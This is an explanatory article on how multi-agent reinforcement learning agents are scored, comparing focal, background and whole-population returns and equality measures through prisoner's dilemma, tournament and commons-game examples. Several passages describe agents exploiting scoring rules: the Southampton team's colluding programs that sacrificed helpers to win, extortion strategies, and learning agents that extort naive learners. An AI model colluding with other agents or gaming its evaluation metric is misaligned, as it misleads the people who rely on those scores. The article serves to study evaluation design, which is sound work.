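# Whose returns count: focal-population and whole-population scoring in multi-agent reinforcement learning evaluation

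## Four ways to score the same group of agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one complete run of the environment, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. If an agent earns one point per apple and eats 40 apples in an episode, its return is 40.

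In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and each agent's actions affect the returns the others can get, so an evaluator must decide whose returns to count. The evaluator can average returns over the agents under test, over the other agents, or over all agents, and can also measure how evenly returns are distributed. These scores can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, because an agent can often raise its own return by taking from the others.

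How much the scores differ depends on the game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems by their rewards. In cooperative games all agents share one reward, so every way of averaging gives the same number. In competitive games the rewards sum to zero, so the group total is always zero and can't show how well the group did. All other games are mixed-motive, meaning that agents have separate rewards and interests that partly agree and partly conflict.

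Many mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which the choice that benefits each individual leaves the group worse off. In a shared fishing ground, for example, each boat gains by taking more, but all boats lose when the stock collapses. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extended the idea from games with a single choice to sequential social dilemmas, which unfold over many steps and in which cooperating means following a whole course of behaviour.

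### Focal and background agents

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests built at DeepMind and described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). The agents being tested are the focal population. The evaluator supplies the other agents, called the background population, which the focal agents never meet in training. The substrate is the map, the objects and the rules of the game. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and a fixed number of places for focal agents.

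A scenario runs in resident mode when focal agents outnumber background agents, and in visitor mode when background agents are the majority. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the need for both with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or will soon dominate the road, and they have to behave well in either case. Residents mostly have to cooperate with one another, even when a few unfamiliar agents are present, while visitors have to work out the existing conventions and follow them.

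### The formulas

Write $r_i^t$ for the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$. Its return over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i^t .$$

Now let $N$ agents be present, $m$ of them focal, and let $c_i$ equal 1 if agent $i$ is focal and 0 if it belongs to the background. The three averages are

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i, \qquad B = \frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-c_i) R_i, \qquad W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i .$$

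$F$ is the focal per-capita return, $B$ the background per-capita return and $W$ the whole-population per-capita return. Because play involves chance, evaluators average each over many episodes. Leibo and colleagues made $F$ their primary measure because they wanted a clearly interpretable way to compare algorithms. They proposed $B$ as a secondary measure, reasoning that harm to the background agents may indicate what the trained agents would do to people.

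Some authors use the sum instead of the mean for the whole-population figure and call it collective return or utilitarian welfare. Some divide by episode length and call it efficiency. If the number of agents and steps is fixed, all these versions rank outcomes the same way.

The three averages are tied together by head count:

$$W = \frac{m}{N}F + \frac{N-m}{N}B .$$

In a group of one visitor and seven residents, the visitor's return counts for one eighth of $W$ and the residents' returns count for the rest.

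None of these averages depends on how the returns are spread within the group it covers. For that, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Their equality measure is one minus the Gini coefficient. With $V$ for the total return of the whole group, it comes to

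$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{2NV}\sum_{i,j} |R_i - R_j| .$$

The sum adds the gap in returns between every two agents, counting each pair twice, and the fraction in front scales it by the group's size and total return. $E$ is 1 if all agents earn the same positive return and $1/N$ if one agent earns the group's entire return.

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives. They reported equality alongside efficiency, sustainability (how late in the episode rewards arrive, on average) and peace (how rarely agents knock one another out of play). *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still pairs the group's total reward with a Gini-based equality measure, and adds a measure of how evenly agents share the labour. Du and colleagues found that researchers in the mixed-motive studies they reviewed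 all valued collective return but had little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and that many had devised measures that fit only one game.

### A prisoner's dilemma for eight players

The scores can differ even in a small example such as the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual notation, each player gets $R = 3$ if both cooperate and $P = 1$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T = 5$ and the cooperator gets $S = 0$.

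*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection ($R > P$), being exploited ($R > S$) and taking turns at exploiting each other ($2R > T + S$). Players must also have a motive to defect, which may be greed, where defecting on a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating ($T > R$), fear, where mutual defection is better than being exploited ($P > S$), or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both, so a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does.

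The condition that matters for scoring is $2R > T + S$, which here is $6 > 5$. When a player defects on a cooperator instead of cooperating, the defector gains 2 and the victim loses 3, so the pair's total falls by 1. A group total therefore includes only this small net loss and hides the larger transfer from the victim to the defector.

Suppose eight players each meet every other player once, so each plays seven games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a Melting Pot arena with the same payoffs and number of players, where agents walk around a map, gather resources that stand for cooperation or defection, and choose whom to confront. The round robin leaves out the map, the gathering and the choice of opponent, and keeps only the payoff arithmetic.

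| Setting | What the focal agents do | Focal mean | Background mean | Whole-population mean | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One focal agent, seven cooperators | Defects | 35 | 18 | 20.1 | 0.91 |
| One focal agent, seven cooperators | Cooperates | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Seven focal agents, one cooperator | Cooperate with each other, defect on the outsider | 23 | 0 | 20.1 | 0.875 |
| Seven focal agents, one cooperator | Cooperate with everyone | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
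| Seven focal agents, one cooperator | Defect on everyone | 11 | 0 | 9.6 | 0.875 |
| One focal agent, seven defectors | Cooperates | 0 | 11 | 9.6 | 0.875 |
| One focal agent, seven defectors | Defects | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

### One visitor among seven cooperators

Suppose a single focal agent visits seven players who cooperate unconditionally. If it cooperates too, each of the eight earns 7 × 3 = 21. If it defects, it earns 7 × 5 = 35, and each of the seven cooperators earns 6 × 3 = 18, because they still get 3 from one another but nothing from the focal agent.

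The defector's focal return is much higher than the cooperator's, 35 to 21. The whole-population mean is slightly higher with the cooperator, at 21 compared with 20.1, because the defector's group earns only 35 + 7 × 18 = 161 in total. Equality is also slightly lower in the defector's group. The defector earns 17 points more than each of the seven hosts, so the gaps sum to 238 when every pair is counted twice. Dividing by 2 × 8 × 161 = 2,576 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.09 and an equality of 0.91.

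Focal scoring can therefore reward exploitation. In this setting, an exploitative visitor earns two thirds more than an honest one. Agapiou and colleagues include a scenario of this kind and state that unconditional defection earns the highest possible reward there. They add that a focal agent cannot know in advance that its hosts will keep cooperating whatever it does.

That uncertainty is the main defence of focal scoring. In another scenario in the same arena, the seven hosts cooperate until a co-player defects on them, then defect for the rest of the episode. A visitor who cooperates does well there and one who defects does badly, even though only the visitor's own return counts. In the round robin, each pair meets only once, so nobody can retaliate. Focal scoring rewards exploitation wherever the background agents tolerate it, and how much this distorts a test suite depends on how many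 such backgrounds the suite contains. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the top entries in a Melting Pot contest that used the focal score were more likely to score high in scenarios that didn't require prosocial ability.

### Seven residents and one outsider

With the proportions reversed, seven focal agents play with one unconditional cooperator. If the focal agents can recognise one another, they might cooperate among themselves and defect only on the outsider. Each then earns 6 × 3 + 5 = 23, and the outsider earns nothing from its seven games. If they cooperate with everyone, all eight players earn 21. If they defect on everyone, each focal agent earns 6 × 1 + 5 = 11 and the outsider again earns nothing.

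Focal scoring still ranks exploitation first, but its margin has shrunk to 2 points, while residents who cooperate with each other outscore those who defect on everyone by 12. Agapiou and colleagues likewise observe that in their version of this scenario, the focal players' earnings depend mostly on how well they cooperate with one another. A resident-mode score therefore mainly measures cooperation within the focal population, with a small bonus for defecting on the guest.

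The whole-population mean does worse here. The total is 7 × 23 = 161, the same as when the lone visitor defected on seven hosts, so the mean is again 20.1. It doesn't show that a single player now loses all 21 of its points, whereas before, seven hosts each lost 3.

The match follows from the number of meetings in which a defector exploits a cooperator. If $m$ focal agents defect on $N-m$ cooperators and all other meetings are cooperative, there are $m(N-m)$ such meetings, and each lowers the group's total by one point. The group therefore loses seven points whether one agent exploits seven or seven exploit one. But each victim loses $3m$ points, which is 3 in the first case and 21 in the second. A mean over everyone can thus hide large losses to a minority, and the smaller the minority, the less its losses move the mean.

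Equality does differ, but only slightly (0.875 against 0.91). When one agent in a group of $N$ gets nothing and the rest earn equal amounts, $E$ is exactly $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.875 for a group of eight. For a group of a hundred it would be 0.99, which most readers would take to mean a fair society.

Trained agents also produce outcomes like this. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents in Clean Up, a game in which agents eat apples for reward and must clean a river, for no reward, to keep the apples growing. The most productive group gathered 1,530 apples an episode. Its poorest member earned nothing throughout the measured period, and its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning. Another group, whose agents were averse to unequal outcomes, gathered about 12% fewer apples, but each member took about a fifth of the apples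 and did a similar share of the cleaning. An evaluator who looks only at the total would choose the first group.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore report two more figures. One is simply the lowest return of any agent. The other is Nash welfare, a geometric mean, which for non-negative returns they compute as

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+R_i)\right) - 1 .$$

Nash welfare equals the ordinary mean when all returns are equal and drops sharply when any of them nears zero. In the most productive Clean Up group, the ordinary mean was about 300 apples and Nash welfare only 70, while in the group that shared the work, both were 270. In the eight-player example, Nash welfare is 21 when everyone cooperates, 19.6 when one visitor exploits seven hosts and 15.1 when seven residents exploit one guest. The two cases of exploitation have the same mean, but their Nash welfare differs. Their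 lowest returns differ even more, at 18 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### One visitor among seven defectors

Now the focal agent visits seven players who always defect. If it also defects, each player scores 1 in every game, and all eight finish with 7. If it cooperates, it scores 0, while each of the other seven scores 5 against it and 1 against each of the remaining six, for a total of 11.

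Here the whole-population mean favours a visitor that lets the hosts exploit it. When the visitor cooperates, the group's total rises from 56 to 77 and the mean from 7 to 9.6, because each meeting with the visitor now yields 5 points instead of 2, and the host collects all 5. In any prisoner's dilemma in which $T + S$ exceeds $2P$, an evaluator who grades by the group total will likewise prefer an agent that lets defectors exploit it to one that protects itself. Focal scoring gives the more sensible order, with 7 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

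Someone who cares only about total welfare could accept this result, since the group has more points. But the players who defected receive the whole gain, plus 7 of the visitor's own points. A developer who selected agents on this basis would select ones that any defector can exploit.

Agapiou and colleagues list no arena scenario with a lone visitor among defectors, but the same conflict arises in one where two unconditional defectors join six focal agents. Under the round-robin rules, focal agents who cooperate with everybody earn 15 each and the defectors earn 31 each, for a whole-population mean of 19. If the focal agents cooperate with each other and defect on the visitors, they earn 17 each and the visitors earn 7 each, and the mean drops to 14.5. Agapiou and colleagues recommend the second policy, probably after an initial attempt at cooperation because the focal agents do not know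 at first who the defectors are, even though it gets a lower whole-population score.

Two rows of the table also have the same returns, with seven players ending with 11 and one with 0. In one row, seven focal agents defect on everyone, and in the other, a single focal agent cooperates among seven defectors. The whole-population mean and the equality figure are the same in both rows because neither depends on which agents are under test, but the focal score is 11 for the defectors and 0 for the cooperator.

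### Limits of the equality formula

Adding a measure of equality to the total fixes some of this, but equality doesn't reflect how much the group earns. It is 1 when eight players all defect and earn 7 each, and also when all eight cooperate and earn 21 each. Equality also depends on the period over which returns are added up. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before comparing agents, which distinguishes a group whose members take turns at an unpleasant job from one in which the same agents always do it. If equality were calculated one episode at a time, the two groups could have identical scores.

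Negative rewards can push the formula's result outside its supposed range. Mohamed and colleagues also used a game named Escape Room, in which pulling a lever costs an agent 1 point and every agent at the door gains 10 if enough others pull at the same moment. With five agents, three pullers are enough. If four pull and one goes to the door, the returns are 10 and four times −1, which total only 6. The Gini coefficient is then 1.47, so equality is −0.47, below its supposed minimum of 0. *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026), which studies a prisoner's dilemma on a changing network, avoids this problem by dividing by the sum of absolute payoffs. It also uses $N-1$ in place of $N$ so that the index can approach 1 even in a small group. Its version gives an inequality of 0.79 for the same episode.

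Comparing returns is harder when agents do not start from the same position. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects on a partner who cooperates, the defector serves five years and the partner three, so raw returns make the exploiter look worse off. They rescale each agent's payoffs to that agent's own best and worst outcomes, which gives the defector a score of 1 and the victim 0. They are concerned with training rewards that push agents towards equal returns, which they found can encourage the disadvantaged agent to defect. An evaluator who applies the Gini formula to raw returns also compares agents without adjusting for their different starting positions.

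## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments and strategies that extort

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play it against one another. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the results as a guide to playing the game well.

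Fourteen programs entered Axelrod's tournament, and he added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200. Axelrod ranked the programs by their own total points. Each program was therefore a focal population of one, the other entries were its background, and its partners' earnings didn't count for or against it.

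The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, against 500 for the runner-up.

### Most points, fewest wins

Tit for tat can never outscore its partner. It defects only after the partner has defected, so each time it earns 5 points by defecting against a cooperating partner, the partner has already done the same to it. At the end of a game, it is either tied with its partner or 5 points behind.

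Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, ranked the same entries by how many partners each had outscored, and tit for tat came last. In the score table they reprint, Joss, a version of tit for tat that occasionally defects unprovoked, outscored 12 of its 14 partners and tied with the other two, but finished twelfth on points. It beat tit for tat by 230 points to 225, though each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

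Points and wins were almost uncorrelated across all 15 programs (rank correlation −0.10). Rapoport and colleagues suggest that Axelrod may have chosen total points to encourage cooperation, and they think most entrants had written their programs to win individual games. Counting only a program's own return did not reward exploitation in this tournament, because many partners retaliated.

### How the field decided the winner

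Eight of the programs were "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect. They earned close to 600 points from one another, so their ranking relative to each other depended on their scores against the other programs, mostly two that Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for tat earned 597 from each kingmaker. Six of the other seven nice programs earned between 158 and 309 from one of the kingmakers, Downing.

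Rapoport and colleagues tested how much this mattered by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending the top scorer of each group to a final. They worked through all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30%. When they matched only the eight nice programs, tit for tat tied for last place.

Axelrod then ran a larger tournament, whose 62 entrants knew the earlier results and could design their programs accordingly (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Tit for tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats and a similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so different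 random numbers in 1980 could easily have produced a different winner.

The original programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average. Knight and colleagues then added every possible set of one to four newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies. Tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of those tournaments, depending on the number of newcomers. But when they added all 209 at once, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came 16th, and tit for tat finished lower. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by machine. The trained strategies cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker programs.

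All of these runs used the same scoring rule. An own-return score measures how well a program does against a particular set of opponents, and tit for tat's reputation came from a set in which many authors had written programs to cooperate with it.

### The Southampton entry

For a twentieth-anniversary competition in 2004, Graham Kendall and his co-organisers let entrants submit several programs each. They also ran a noisy league, in which each move had a small chance of coming out wrong. The competition had 223 entries. A University of Southampton group supplied 112 of them, in four teams of 28, according to *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007). *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reported 60, but a rival entrant's count agrees with the Southampton group's.

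Each Southampton program opened every game with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password, a device that entrants to the 2023 Melting Pot contest also used. One sequence marked a team's leader and another its ordinary members. After the opening, a member did one of three things:

- If the partner was the leader, the member cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected. The leader earned 5 points a round and the member nothing.
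- If the partner was another member, both cooperated.
- If the partner was an outsider, the member defected for the rest of the game.

The leader played an ordinary strategy such as tit for tat against outsiders. Because noise could garble the password, the team used an error-correcting code from communications engineering. The code lengthened a four-move password to seven moves, so a teammate could still recognize it if one move was wrong.

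Southampton programs took the top three places in the standard league. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list the winner's score as 117,057 and the best score from outside the team as 100,611. Rogers and colleagues report a 13% lead over the nearest rival in the noisy competition. Grossman noted that the team also had many programs at the bottom of the table.

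Slany and Kienreich had entered teams of their own, and they calculated how easily a team could win by adding helpers. In a 200-round game, a helper gives its leader about 1,000 points, while an outsider that defects in return gets only about 200. With 100 more helpers, their best team program would have scored 196,291 points instead of 96,291 and won by a wide margin. They had submitted more than 10,000 copies of one helper, but the organisers accepted only one. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, told Grossman that about 20 colluding programs would have been enough to win.

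### Scoring the team instead of its best member

The competition ranked individual programs, so the points that helpers gave up did not hurt the team in the ranking. In Crooked Timber's *Iterated PD* (2004), the economist John Quiggin commented that the win depended on this scoring, since the team's average was apparently low.

Scoring a team by the average of all its members removes the reward for sacrifice. In each round where a member lets the leader exploit it, the pair earns one point less than it would from mutual cooperation, so the team would raise its average by having all its members, including the leader, cooperate with each other.

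However, the team can still benefit from the rest of its behaviour. Rogers and colleagues simulated small teams in a field of 18 standard strategies, with one move in ten going wrong. The table gives average points per round without a team and with a team of five. The means for the rivals and for all players are calculated from the individual scores Rogers and colleagues list.

| | No team | Team of five |
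|---|---|---|
| Team leader | – | 2.57 |
| Mean of the team | – | 2.35 |
| Best rival | 2.41 | 2.22 |
| Mean of the 18 rivals | 2.20 | 2.04 |
| Mean of all players | 2.20 | 2.11 |

The five-member team's mean was higher than any single rival's score. The same was true of teams of three and four, but not of a team of two. If the members had cooperated with their leader instead of serving it, the five-member team's mean would have risen by only about 0.03 points a round. All 18 rivals earned less than they had without the team, which lowered the background mean, and the whole-population mean also fell. A score based on the team's mean would put the team first without reflecting either drop.

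Noise accounted for part of the team's result. When moves go wrong, strategies like tit for tat easily fall into cycles of retaliation, whereas teammates who have recognised each other keep cooperating. Noise also changes the payoff from defecting on outsiders. Among the 18 standard strategies alone, a program that always defected earned 2.28 points a round with noise, slightly more than tit for tat's 2.25. Without noise it earned 2.18 and tit for tat 2.65. Defecting on every outsider therefore lowers a team's mean score when outsiders retaliate reliably, and a team scored by that mean would have reason to stop. It would still have reason to defect on any outsider that didn't retaliate, as the seven residents did with their guest in the eight-player example.

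In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs and added a league with one entry per team. The limit didn't stop teams from winning. A Southampton leader won the noisy league by 5%, and Slany and Kienreich won the standard league with a leader and 20 helpers. Other researchers proposed running repeated tournaments and removing the lowest scorer after each, expecting this to eliminate helpers first. Rogers and colleagues tested this with noise, removing the program with the lowest cumulative score each time. Teams of three or more always won, because their helpers ranked near the top and the procedure removed the teams' rivals instead.

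Collusion is also hard to detect. Slany and Kienreich suspected that two very low-scoring programs in the single-entry league were helping the winner. They decided the pattern was probably accidental after finding that the same programs also gave way to their own entry, with which the programs had no arrangement.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a different objection in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004). A helper gains nothing by helping, so a mutant that recognised leaders, defected on them and played tit for tat with everyone else would do better than the helpers. If the more successful programs reproduced, helpers would die out, and leaders would then lose their advantage. Jennings told Grossman that early results suggested the opposite in a version where players on a grid copy successful neighbours. Shalizi's argument seems right if each program's survival depends on its own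 score. It doesn't apply where one developer owns all the programs and cares only about the best result, as in 2004.

*Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) used this effect by giving the tournament's winner the cumulative payoff of all the agents, to encourage collusion and study how it develops.

### Extortion by a single player

Teams exploit partners who have agreed to it in advance. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a single player can obtain an unequal split from a partner who has agreed to nothing. They described a family of strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores whatever the partner does. Write $s_X$ for the average points per round of the player using the strategy and $s_Y$ for the partner's. An extortion strategy enforces

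$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1), \qquad \chi > 1 .$$

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. For every point the partner earns above that level, the extortioner earns $\chi$ points above it.

For $\chi = 3$, one such strategy uses only the outcome of the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if it cooperated and the partner defected, 7/26 if it defected and the partner cooperated, and 0 if both defected.

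| Previous round (extortioner, partner) | Change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating | $(x-1) - 3(y-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperates, defects | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defects, cooperates | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The middle column gives the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round minus its previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the entry is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column uses the payoffs $x$ and $y$ that the extortioner and the partner received in the previous round. Each of its entries is 26 times the middle entry, so it must average zero as well. That average is $(s_X - 1) - 3(s_Y - 1)$, which gives the relation above. None of this depends on the partner's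 strategy, so the partner can't escape the relation by playing differently.

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 41/11, or 3.73 points a round, while the partner averages 21/11, or 1.91. Compared with mutual cooperation, where both would get 3, the extortioner gains 0.73 and the partner loses 1.09, so their combined score falls by only 0.36. Unconditional cooperation is still the partner's highest-scoring reply, and any reply that lowers the partner's score lowers the extortioner's by three times as much.

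Counting pairwise wins would favor extortion, since in a long game an extortioner never scores less than its partner. Under Axelrod's total-points rule, an extortioner does well only if its partners give in, so it scores poorly in a field full of programs that retaliate. When two extortioners with $\chi = 3$ meet, each tries to enforce the relation on the other, and both can succeed only if each scores 1. Tit for tat keeps the two players' long-run scores equal, so when it meets an extortioner, both players again score 1.

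Knight and colleagues expanded Axelrod's second field with a set of strategies that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had used to test zero-determinant play. The zero-determinant strategies finished at many different places in the ranking. A generous one won overall, with 2.83 points a round. It ensures that it falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by twice as much as its partner does. Like tit for tat, it came first on total points without outscoring its partners in the long run.

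### People and language models as partners

People often refuse the split. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe and colleagues had volunteers play repeated games against computer programs, some extortionate and others generous. The extortioners outscored their human partners, but the generous programs earned more on average than the extortioners did, because people facing extortion withheld full cooperation even though this reduced their own earnings. In the example with $\chi = 3$, a partner who gives up 0.5 points a round reduces the extortioner's score by 1.5, so someone who cares about fairness can punish extortion at a fairly small loss.

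In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested language models against the same kinds of opponent. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four fixed programs, two extortionate and two generous. The researchers measured how much more the model cooperated with the generous programs and how far its cooperation dropped after the opponent exploited it. They argue that average scores alone hide these differences. For example, an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player both earn 3 points a round with a cooperative partner, so an exploitative partner is needed to show which of them is easy to exploit.

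Models trained mainly to follow instructions tended not to retaliate. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to favour immediate payoffs, which weakened long-term cooperation. A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of these reasoning models reciprocate more. The models were small and open, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

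### Agents that shape how others learn

An extortion strategy gains most against a partner that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own return, as many reinforcement learning agents do. A naive learner treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment and follows whatever change improves its score. If it finds its best reply to the extortion strategy with $\chi = 3$, it cooperates unconditionally and earns 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner earns 3.73.

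Researchers call the deliberate use of this effect opponent shaping. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Chris Lu and colleagues trained an agent that chose a new policy before each episode, based on both players' current policies. The partner then learned from the episode. The agent's reward was its return over the entire series of episodes, so it could accept a low return early if that taught the partner to cooperate later. Lu and colleagues reported that the agent exploited naive learners almost as much as the game allowed and discovered extortion on its own. Two such agents learned to cooperate with each other.

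Whether the naive learner is worse off depends on the baseline. Two naive learners often end up defecting on each other and earn 1 point each. A learner that earns 1.91 points against an extortioner gets almost twice that, so a background return measured against mutual defection would show the shaper helping its partner. Measured against mutual cooperation, which earns 3 points each, the learner loses more than a third. An evaluator who adds the partner's return to the score still has to decide what the partner would have earned otherwise.

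Alexander Meulemans and colleagues reached a related result in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025). Their learning-aware agents, which take into account that co-players are learning too, also extorted naive learners. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation by making it the better choice. Cooperation emerged in training pools that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but not in pools of learning-aware agents alone, because it was the naive learners that gave the others a reason to learn extortion.

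## Commons and public-goods games scored by group outcomes

Axelrod and later tournament organisers ranked individual programs, but researchers who train groups of agents on a shared resource have mostly measured how well the whole group does. An early and influential example is the commons game that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind.

Twelve agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth 1 point. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples remain within two squares, 5% if three or four remain, 1% if one or two remain, and zero if none do. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent gains in the short run by collecting apples as fast as it can, but the group would collect more over the episode if everyone left some apples on each patch.

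Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from play for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the target can't eat while it is out, and the shooter spends time aiming instead of eating. In some of the laboratory experiments with people that inspired the game, participants paid a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues preferred the time-out because it affects the game itself and not only the scores.

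Each agent learned separately from its own reward. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, and its return rose steadily. In a group, returns could fall as the agents became better at collecting apples, so an agent's own return was a poor measure of how the group was doing.

### Efficiency, sustainability and peace

Perolat and colleagues therefore reported four measures side by side. One is the Gini-based equality figure defined earlier. The other three, averaged over episodes, are

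$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar t_i, \qquad P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^t .$$

$U$ is efficiency, the group's reward per step. $S$ is sustainability, where $\bar t_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward. $P$ is peace, where $a_i^t$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in play at step $t$ and 0 if the beam has removed it. With twelve agents, peace is 12 if no agent is ever removed and 9 if three agents are out at every step.

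Sustainability depends on when agents eat. A group that eats at a steady rate for 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that eats steadily but runs out of apples halfway through scores about 250. The score doesn't depend on how much each agent eats. If one agent eats 500 apples at a steady rate and another eats a single apple at step 900, their average is 700, which is higher than the roughly 500 they would score if both ate steadily.

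Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of seven agents in Commons Harvest, a later name for the commons game, with a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Two types of group had the same sustainability, 195. In one, the agents ate 416 apples and the poorest earned about 8 points. In the other, they ate 657, but a single agent took about 560 of them and the poorest earned less than 1 point. A third type lost an average of 1,935 points an episode, which only heavy use of the beam could cause. Its sustainability was still 88, almost twice the 46 of ordinary selfish learners, because the formula counts only the steps on which an agent gains points and ignores points lost to the beam.

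### Three phases of training

The agents in the original commons game went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues named naivety, tragedy and maturity.

The naivety phase lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by moving at random and eating any apples they came across, so apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was close to its peak. They found no benefit in using the beam and soon stopped, which raised the peace score.

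The tragedy phase lasted from about episode 900 to episode 1,500. The agents had learned to find and eat apples so quickly that the patches couldn't recover, and both sustainability and efficiency fell sharply. At the worst point, the apples were gone about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random.

In the maturity phase, after about episode 1,500, the agents learned that they could get more apples by knocking out a competitor when apples were scarce. They then learned to do the same when apples were less scarce, and peace declined steadily. Meanwhile, efficiency and sustainability rose and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels. With some agents always out of play, fewer were eating at once and the apples had time to regrow. Forty hits keep the equivalent of one agent out for a whole 1,000-step episode.

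Efficiency was thus about the same at the start of training, when the agents wandered at random, as at the end, when they were shooting one another. Peace alone would have been just as misleading, since the agents had largely stopped using the beam before the collapse. In a control run without the beam, where no agent could be put out of play, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and final sustainability was considerably lower. The four measures together show what happened, but an evaluator ranking two groups still has to decide how much peace to give up for a larger harvest.

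### Exclusion and inequality

To see whether an agent could take over part of the commons, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a small territory and drive the others out. It usually kept a healthy stock of apples there and earned more than the other eleven, which depleted most of the rest of the map. Scoring only the agent with the beam would have made its policy look both profitable and sustainable.

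In the next experiments, every agent had the beam and the walls differed between maps. Some maps had four enclosed regions with one entrance each, another had extra entrances, and another had no interior walls. Returns were more unequal where a single agent could easily defend a region, because the first agent to learn to do this could take most of the apples for a long time.

How long the advantage lasted depended on the map. The researchers identified the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. The other agents eventually caught up when the four enclosed regions were equally productive, but never did when one region was richer. On the maps that were harder to defend, learning first brought no such advantage. An equality figure for a single episode can't distinguish these cases.

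### Schelling diagrams

None of the four measures shows what an individual agent would gain by changing its behaviour. Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to show this. It reduces the game to a choice between two policies, here one that uses the beam and one that doesn't. Two curves show an agent's average return under each policy, plotted against the number of other agents that refrain from using the beam. A third curve shows the average return across all agents.

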